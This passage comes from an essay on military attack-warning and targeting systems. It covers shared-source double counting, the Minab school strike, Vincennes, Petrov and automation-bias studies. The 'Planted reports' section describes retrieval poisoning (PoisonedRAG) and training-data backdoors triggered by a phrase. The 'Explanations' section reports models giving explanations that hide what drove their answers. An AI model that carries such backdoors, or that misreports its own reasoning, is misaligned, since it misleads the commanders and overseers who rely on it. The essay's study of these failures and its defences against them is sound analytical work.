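Now suppose all three reports came from one dockworker. He told the allied service, an official there told a reporter, and the diplomat read the story in the newspaper. The second and third reports add no evidence, so the odds are only 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

The reports may give little sign of this. They have different authors, dates and wording, and the diplomat may not have mentioned the newspaper. A fused display hides the problem if it shows one symbol at the submarine base labelled "torpedoes loading, 3 sources", because the label would be the same in both cases. Under the simple cost-loss rule, 91% would have passed the 80% threshold for a pre-emptive strike, while 9% justified only raising readiness.

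Usually the staff doesn't know whether reports share a source. It is tempting to split the difference and settle on about 50%, but the right answer is much lower. Suppose each source would produce such a report in 50% of weeks before an attack and 5% of other weeks. Three independent sources would all be wrong together in only one peaceful week in 8,000. A single shared source would be wrong in one week in 20, and all three reports would then be wrong at once. If s is the chance, judged before any report arrived, that the three share a source, the likelihood ratio is

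[(1 − s) × 0.5³ + s × 0.5] / [(1 − s) × 0.05³ + s × 0.05].

| Chance that the reports share one source | Probability of attack after all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a 1% chance of a hidden shared source lowers the probability of attack from 91% to 68%. These figures depend on the assumed error rates and on the assumption that a shared source produces either all three reports or none. But agreement between reports can justify a very high probability only if the staff has almost ruled out a shared source.

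In the earlier network example, one readiness order caused three real events, whereas here one man claimed an event that may never have happened.

### Tracking dependence, or allowing for it

The best remedy is to give every original observation a permanent number and attach that number to everything derived from it. Suppose the allied report and the newspaper story both carry number 17, and the diplomat's cable carries 17 and 42 because he also spoke to a sailor. The software can then count two observations instead of three reports. If the sailor's account also has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of attack is about 50%. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a common format for such links.

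Secrecy makes sources hard to trace, because the allied service won't name the dockworker and the newspaper won't name its official. A service could give each source a permanent code that doesn't reveal their identity, but if two services had separately recruited the same dockworker, he would have two codes. Analysts can sometimes link two reports through a shared detail, such as the same wrong pier number, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the reports are independent.

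Ship tracks have a similar problem. Suppose one ship sends another its estimate of a contact's position, with a standard deviation of 2 miles, and the second ship sends the same estimate back as part of its own picture. If the first ship treats the returned estimate as new, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 miles. If it counts the estimate four times, the standard deviation falls to 1 mile, though nobody has observed the contact again.

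Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a solution in 1997 called covariance intersection. For a single quantity such as north–south position, it calculates the combined standard deviation σ from

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²,

where w is between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to 1, two estimates with a standard deviation of 2 miles give a combined standard deviation of 2 miles, however often the ships exchange them.

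The same idea works for reports of an attack. Raising each of the three likelihood ratios to the power of one third and multiplying them gives 10, which means a 9% chance of attack. This avoids false certainty, but if the three reports are independent, it understates a 91% chance of attack as 9%. A staff with time to investigate would do better to show both figures and try to find out which assumption is right.

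### The school in Minab

The Minab school strike is a well-documented recent case of stale military data, though it was a failure of targeting rather than attack warning. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October, so the account of what went wrong inside the US military comes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The changes to the site are easier to verify because commercial satellites photographed them.

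Reports differ on how many people the strike on the Iranian school killed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News attributes the same figures of 156 dead and 120 children to Amnesty International. The two counts may share a source, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm them. Military Times gave 168 as the minimum total, not the number of children. One outlet may have copied the number from another without saying what it counted, or the sources may have counted different things.

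When the US struck a girls' school in Iran, its targeting database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The building had once been inside the neighboring base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the site had three public entrances and a sports field, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. The school also had its own website.

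An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the record. These details come from a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

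The age of the images doesn't fully explain the error. The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. But images from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody compared them with the label. A record with separate dates for the image and the label would help investigators tell which happened.

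The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often enter its data by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still authoritative under targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical information on several thousand targets there took more than a year. Outdated data was also a problem before AI targeting. In 1999, outdated maps contributed to an American airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that killed three people.

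MIDB is also the military's baseline source on installations and forces around the world, so stale entries could mislead people who assess an adversary's posture. It might still list a closed pier as a submarine base, or omit a new base.

#### The warnings on old records

CNN reported in July that the targeting software flagged some records as old and prompted users to verify them again, but that senior commanders set the alerts aside. According to CNN's account, summarized in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

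Updating mobile targets first addresses the risk that a target has moved, but a building's use can change while its location stays the same. Suppose 300 fixed sites have ten-year-old records, and each site has a 0.5% chance per year of passing into civilian use. After ten years the chance for each site is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, so about 15 of the 300 would no longer be military. A ship tracker automatically adds uncertainty when no new reports arrive, whereas a database label looks the same after ten years even though it may be out of date.

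In this example, 95% of the flagged sites are still military, so an alert on every old record would not have singled out the school. But a 5% chance of bombing civilians easily justifies looking at a new image. These were fixed sites chosen before the war, so commanders had far more time than a crew under attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing", according to The Free Press Journal.

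#### What staff expected of Maven

The school was entered in the Maven Smart System under its old label, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Target-list work that had taken staff hours in earlier wars took several minutes. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies. It is not clear why they expected this.

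Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

An officer who wrongly expects Maven to check for errors will treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a record is correct. Suppose a record has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the officer believes that Maven would flag 90% of wrong records and no correct ones. When no flag appears, the officer will lower their estimate of the chance of error to about 0.5%. If Maven doesn't perform the check, the chance is still 5%.

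The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are compatible. Commanders may have dismissed alerts in the targeting databases while other staff waited for Maven to raise its own. The alerts may also have disappeared when the records moved into Maven, but no published account establishes this.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. People who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to the staff who assess civilian harm. Both accounts can be right, because people created the false label and failed to correct it, and misplaced trust in the software may have given them less reason to check. The evidence for the false label is much stronger, since it includes satellite images and several investigations, while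 the claim about trust rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such checks are feasible, but nobody can tell how far to rely on them without knowing how many errors they missed.

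#### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April. By early July, the Pentagon had still not ordered the usual detailed review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had blocked others from examining the case, but a US official said the independent inquiry replaced the usual review and took longer because the failures went back years. If Cohen's source is right, officers planning later strikes may have missed useful lessons.

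In October, sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. United Nations investigators have concluded that there are reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

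The press coverage also has a shared-source problem. The Free Press Journal and Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian article, both summarize Bloomberg's September investigation. Aydogan and Straight Arrow News both summarize CNN. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the June findings to the Los Angeles Times, although Bloomberg did the reporting. These five articles rest on three pieces of reporting, whose anonymous sources may overlap, so they are not five independent confirmations.

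### When test data looked like an attack

On November 9, 1979, a mistake about where data came from caused a false attack warning. Computers at the joint American and Canadian air defence command (NORAD) displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, reports that the same attack appeared at four command posts, including the Pentagon's. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile, and the alarm ended after about six minutes.

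The missiles on the displays came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. The records should have carried a label marking them as simulated, and the live displays should have rejected any record with that label. NORAD went further and built a separate test site, which is safer because software can drop a label. The agreement between the four command posts provided no confirmation, because all four displays got their data from NORAD.

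The direct check worked because it bypassed the shared computer. Suppose that on a given morning the chance of a massive attack is one in a million and the chance of test data reaching the displays is one in 10,000. Based on the display alone, test data would be 100 times as likely as an attack. If the satellites and the radars would each independently miss such an attack 1% of the time, and neither detects one, an attack becomes another 10,000 times less likely.

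This was tactical warning, so sensors could settle the question within minutes. The dockworker's report about torpedoes would be harder to check, even with a satellite photograph of the pier.

### Planted reports

Besides placing stories in the news, an adversary can feed a false report to a known informant or broadcast false AIS positions. Language models have made written deception easier. One person can now produce twenty versions of a story in different languages and styles, which a check for duplicate text would miss.

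Planted text can reach a language model when the model searches a collection of documents. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false passages for each chosen question to collections containing millions of texts. The models then gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each passage had to support the false answer and resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it. The test favored the attackers, who knew the questions in advance and could add text to the collection. An outsider can't easily add text to a classified archive, but can publish articles that an open-source news feed will collect.

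Planted text can also enter a model through its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number needed was about the same for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it produce subtly false claims about a fleet, so the result doesn't show that such a deception would work.

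Evidence from public chatbots is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only about 5% of chatbot answers repeated such claims. They attributed the problem mainly to a shortage of reliable sources on some subjects. The questions probably account for much of the difference, since NewsGuard built its test around claims the network had spread. Their explanation is still worrying for a navy, because few reliable sources cover activity at a remote naval port.

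One defence is to limit the combined effect that reports of unknown origin can have on the estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of attack is 50% and twenty reassuring stories appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Treating them as independent lowers it to about 1%, while counting them as one report lowers it only to 44%.

Another defence is for the model to answer from each passage separately and then compare the answers, as Xiang and colleagues proposed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). One or two planted passages then can't control the result, though the method fails if most are planted. Digital signatures can show that an image came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real, so a genuine photograph of a wooden submarine would pass.

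Checking a written report against a different kind of sensor is usually stronger, because the adversary must then falsify both. An adversary can easily publish twenty articles about a quiet port, but to hide torpedo loading from satellites it must work under cover or between passes, which slows the preparations. A headquarters could instead accept reports only from approved sources, but it would then reject the dockworker's reports even when they were true.

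## What a commander can check before acting

A commander may receive only one line, such as "attack within 12 hours, 92%", however carefully the staff has traced its sources. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether to believe it. The commander needs answers to several other questions, and each is hard to answer.

| Question | What would answer it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attack, and when did the 12 hours start? | The written definition and the time of the newest observation | Time, if nobody attached them to the message |
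| Which evidence raised the number most? | The few reports without which it would be much lower | A model whose reasoning nobody can inspect |
| Do those reports share a source? | The origin of each report | Secrecy compartments |
| What would lower the number? | Signs that should have appeared before an attack but haven't | The volume of reports to search |
| How often have such warnings come true? | A record of past warnings and outcomes | Too few attacks |

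The definition and the start of the 12 hours are the quickest to check, and either can change what the 92% means.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. A compartment restricts a secret to the people on a list, so the officer on watch may have a report that submarines are loading torpedoes but not know that it came from a dockworker. A second officer may know about the dockworker but not about the newspaper story that repeats his claim, so neither officer can tell that he is the source of both reports.

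There may be too many reports to check before the attack. If the estimate draws on 400 reports and an officer needs two minutes for each, reading them all takes more than 13 hours, which is too long if the attack is expected in 12. The staff can check only some of the reports, so it has to know which ones matter most. Two well-known incidents show how people choose what to check when they have only minutes.

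### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing the whole time. The crew had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them.

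The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator selected the aircraft on his screen, queried its transponder, and got a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the investigators, the equipment kept receiving signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left, and picked up one from a military aircraft on the ground. This was an association error, in which a real signal is matched to the wrong track.

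Several operators then treated the airliner as an F-14. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend, which made an ambiguous contact look more hostile. Rogers later listed that warning among his reasons for firing.

When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing altitude, and by the end he was shouting. The table compares the system's records with what three crew members remembered.

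| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded | Altitude remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The investigators could not fully explain the error. The petty officer may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of the situation unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's report, but it isn't clear that they reached the same conclusion independently.

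The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude.

Other checks failed too. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Two crew members on USS Sides, a nearby frigate, recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrim flight and telling a more senior officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The admiral in charge of the task force agreed to the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and relied on what the Vincennes told him, so his agreement added no new evidence.

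The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer repeated radio warnings as a sign that it was hostile. But the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. If an attacking fighter would leave such warnings unanswered 95% of the time and a busy airliner 80% of the time, silence is only about 1.2 times as likely from the fighter as from the airliner.

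Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had first meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until about 10, which gained roughly a minute and a half. The crew didn't have time to check everything, but reading the altitude from a console takes a few seconds, so time pressure doesn't explain why nobody checked it. Rogers relied on his air-defense adviser for assessments, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, censured the adviser for not making sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. The defense secretary later had the censure withdrawn.

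Senior officers disagreed about whether the error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had repeated the crew's mistake when he first announced publicly that the plane had been diving.

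Writing about AI sometimes misdescribes the case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it as an example of people rejecting a correct machine, on the grounds that Aegis had identified a civilian airliner. But Crowe wrote in 1988 that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and the "F-14" label came from the crew. Aegis had the correct altitude, but the people making the decision didn't look at it, which is a failure of display and organization more than of trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

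### Stanislav Petrov

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. He correctly judged the alarm false. An encyclopedia entry, *Stanislav Petrov*, attributes the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's reasons were sensible but not equally strong. He had been trained to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and he didn't fully trust the system because it was new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show so few. The low count would then cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. That figure assumes his training was right about American plans, but a real attack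 could have begun with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

Ground radar also showed nothing, but this was weak evidence when Petrov first made up his mind. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that radar would have detected incoming missiles only minutes after the satellites did, and that Petrov had his hunch before the last four launches appeared. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says that he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess. The evidence became stronger as more minutes passed without a radar detection.

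Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, says that he told his commander the system was giving false information. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that he broke his instructions by not reporting the launches. Both could be loose descriptions of the same act, if he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Peace Magazine adds that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so others might have stopped a retaliation even if he had confirmed the attack. Petrov, however, told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake.

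The incident is good evidence that a person can contribute something the machine lacks. The software tested whether the satellites had detected launches, while Petrov considered whether a real American attack would look like what the warning showed. A commander who receives the 92% message can likewise ask what else should be happening if an attack is 12 hours away.

Petrov's correct dismissal of a false alarm can't show how reliable such judgments are. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would miss a real attack. Petrov himself put his chances of being right at 50/50. We know his name because he was right, and famous successes are a poor guide to how well the next officer will judge. To measure the value of a human check, a navy would need to know how often officers reject false alarms and how often they reject real ones.

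### Experiments on trust in machines

Experiments can supply both numbers, at least for simple tasks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public group had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time.

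On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk, because the totals appear to include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice put the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

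Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The data don't support that conclusion well, because the 516 trials in the total seem to include those where cadets had agreed with the AI from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy pictures each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials would have had AI advice, which is close to 516. The advice would have been correct in about 258 trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these, or 89%, as rejections. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, so in most of the 229 they had probably kept an answer that was already correct.

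The gap in automation bias between the public and the cadets looks real, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education helped the cadets. The public also got only 52% right during practice, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice, but the gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. The regression can't adjust for the date, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar.

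Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public's rates barely differed between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response is encouraging for a navy that can label its systems honestly. But the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the study can't show that paying attention to the label improves decisions.

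The experiment covers only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, may be more dangerous for attack warning. Some staff may have made one before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag stale records. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a warning system correctly raises no alarm for several years, its users may stop looking for threats themselves.

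### Explanations

One proposed remedy is to have the system explain its 92%. The explanation might help the commander find the decisive reports, but it could also make a bad number more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people think critically about the output and check it themselves. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

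A model's explanation may also not describe what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

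Newer models may do better, but these results mean a commander can't assume that a model's explanation shows how it reached its estimate. For example, a model might raise its estimate to 92% mainly because an article used the phrase "imminent attack". Its explanation might include accurate information about submarines and cancelled leave but omit the phrase.

The staff can test the system's explanation by changing the evidence. If the system attributes its 92% estimate to a report of torpedo loading, an officer can remove that report and run the estimate again.

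- If the number falls to 30%, the report matters, and checking it is worth the time.
- If it stays at 92%, something else is producing the number, or another report repeats the same claim.

To tell those last two apart, the officer has to remove every report that came from the same source, which requires the provenance records described earlier. The officer should also average several runs, since a language model's answers vary. The test works on a model that nobody can inspect and shows what would lower the number, but it can't show that the torpedo report is true.

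### Combining human and machine judgment

Another remedy is to record a human estimate before anyone sees the machine's. An officer who writes down 15% before seeing the machine's 92% will notice that the difference needs explaining, and might otherwise never have considered a figure that low. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that required them to decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least, so a tired watch team may find ways around them.

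Deciding first doesn't remove the problem, since everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice and some still abandoned a correct answer. For a headquarters, the main value of deciding first is that it exposes disagreement. If the officer's estimate is 15% and the machine's is 92%, one of them probably reflects evidence the other lacks or counts something twice, and averaging them to 54% would hide that.

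Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a fixed procedure for disagreements. One person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

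hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

In this decision tree, one person and the machine each make a judgment, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree also needs fewer people, an average of 1.38 per decision, compared with 2.42 for a vote in which the third person votes only to break a tie.

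Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine decisions. Two involved geopolitical forecasts, and the others covered skin cancer, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. In all six, the tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. The formula predicts a small gain over the machine in the example above, but real people and machines often make the same mistakes, and in these datasets the machine was better than the people.

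That fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, which found that combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. On accuracy alone, the six datasets favor letting the machine decide. But researchers can measure the machine's accuracy on each dataset against known answers, and nobody has such a record for naval attacks. An adversary can also study a machine and try to deceive it, a risk that does not arise with skin tumors.

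The tree needs a yes-or-no question. "Does the evidence justify raising readiness?" is better than "Is an attack more likely than not?" because the machine's threshold for answering yes can then be set to suit the action. The answer to the second question would almost always be no. If the machine always answers no, both officers must agree before the action is triggered, and if it always answers yes, either officer can trigger it alone.

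Suppose each officer independently recognizes 80% of real attacks and wrongly sees one on 5% of quiet days.

| Rule | Attacks recognized | Quiet days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either officer can say yes | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both must say yes | 64% | 0.25% |

The first rule suits precautions that take little effort, and the second suits a strike. Two officers who read the same summary won't make independent errors, so the rules would differ less in practice.

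A navy could also appoint a dissenter to argue that the warning is wrong, though the evidence for this is thin. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The Vincennes had a sincere dissenter, the officer who said "possible COMAIR", and the response was a raised hand. A dissenter would probably be more useful with a specific power, such as the right to have one decisive report checked before anyone fires. The dissenter would also need to be able to argue that a quiet week is dangerous, because disputing only warnings would make the staff less likely to act.

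### Acting while the checks continue

Many people argue that a human must verify a machine's warning before acting on it, because machines make mistakes, adversaries can deceive them, and someone has to be responsible for the result. But checking takes time, and delay also kills people. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired at the aircraft. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The investigation of the Vincennes listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired.

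Both sides are right about different actions. For the 92% message, the useful question is whether any result of a check could change what the commander does. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft would find signs of an attack 80% of the time if one is coming and 10% of the time if none is. If it finds nothing, the odds become

(92/8) × (0.2/0.9) ≈ 2.6,

a probability of about 72%. That is far above the few percent that justified raising readiness under the cost-loss rule, so the commander should raise readiness without waiting for the aircraft. But in the earlier example a pre-emptive strike needed 80%. The flight could move the estimate from above that threshold to below it, so a strike should wait for the result if it can.

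Whether the commander can wait depends on how much harm an hour's delay risks. Assume that an attack is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 12 hours. The chance that it comes during a one-hour wait is then 7.7% (the 92% chance that the warning is true, divided by 12). If being hit first does 100 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 7.7 units. Suppose that a thorough check takes the hour, exposes 90% of false warnings and never dismisses a true one. The check has a 7.2% chance (90% of 8%) of preventing an unnecessary war. If that war would do 80 units of harm, the check prevents an expected 5.8 units, which is less than the 7.7 units risked by waiting.

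If the commander first brings crews to their stations and spreads the ships out, being hit first does half as much damage. The hour's delay then adds only 3.8 units of loss, so the check is worth making. Reversible measures like these give the staff time to find out more because they reduce the harm of being wrong in the meantime.

The case for waiting is stronger if the 92% is too high. If attacks follow only 60% of such warnings, an hour's delay loses 5 units even without precautions, and the check is worth about 29. A commander who doesn't know the system's record should therefore put more effort into checking before a strike, even though the screen shows near certainty. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the tendency to act rather than wait. Displaying a recommended strike beside the 92% could have that effect.

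Reversible measures can tire crews, and an adversary may mistake defensive preparations for preparations to attack, as the section on the cost-loss rule explained. Waking the crews, testing the defensive weapons and redirecting a satellite reveal little, but sending the whole fleet to sea is much more visible and could provoke the attack the commander fears. The commander can take the less visible measures first and set a time for deciding on the rest.

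After a tactical warning, a commander may have almost no reversible actions left. Rogers could warn the aircraft, turn his ship and hold fire for another ten miles, and he did all three. Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every report in battle, but he recommended that the air-defense officers confirm any important report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire. A headquarters can likewise decide before a crisis which two or three reports must be confirmed at the source and who will confirm them.

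## Testing a warning system before and during service

Commanders can't check a warning system in the minutes they have to respond, but a navy can spend months testing it. The National Academies describe two separate phases of aircraft testing. Developmental testing checks the design against its technical specifications, then operational testing checks whether the aircraft can do its mission. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. This sequence suits a warning system poorly because attacks are too rare to appear in an operational test, and the system's software and data keep changing after it enters service. Its testers therefore need several kinds of test, each covering something the others miss.

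### Replaying past crises

The first and cheapest test is to replay a past crisis. Testers give the system only the information headquarters had on a certain date, record its estimate, then move forward a day and repeat.

Setting the cut-off requires care because a report has several dates. If a satellite photographed a port on Monday and the image reached headquarters on Thursday, the system should first receive it on Thursday. A replay of Able Archer that dated each Soviet flight by the day it took place would give the software a full picture that American commanders lacked until two weeks after the exercise ended.

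Testers also need ordinary weeks and military build-ups that ended peacefully, which the Iran war study lacked. They should choose the test periods by a rule fixed before anyone sees a result. Even then, replaying a dozen crises for 30 days each gives 360 forecasts but only 12 outcomes to check them against.

Replaying past crises is a good way to expose faults in a warning system, such as a feed that arrives without dates or an estimate that jumps from 1% to 60% because of one newspaper story. It is a poor guide to future accuracy, partly because a language model may have learned the outcome in training, and partly because today's adversary has different ships and has studied the same crises.

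### Shadow running beside analysts

In a shadow test, the system makes live forecasts that the analysts don't see. The analysts answer the same questions at the same hour, and someone scores both sets once the outcomes are known. This is the fairest comparison between the two because neither can have seen the outcomes beforehand.

A fair comparison needs many questions. Suppose the analysts' average Brier score over 200 questions is 0.16 and the system's is 0.14, and the difference between them on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.15/√200, or about 0.011, so the system's true advantage could be between roughly zero and 0.04. Halving that uncertainty would take 800 questions.

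The US Naval War College used a similar arrangement in Global 21, a wargame with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Analysts loaded the game's data into an AI system called MAGE, kept its findings apart from their own, and compared the two. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk conclude in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that such tools are improving but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools had trouble distinguishing important developments from the background noise of a complicated battle, which is also the central difficulty in warning. But the analysts used MAGE to study the players' decisions, so this is only indirect evidence about forecasting an attack.

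In a shadow test, analysts don't see the system's estimates, so the test can't show whether they would follow them too readily or ignore them once the system is in use.

### Exercises with a known answer

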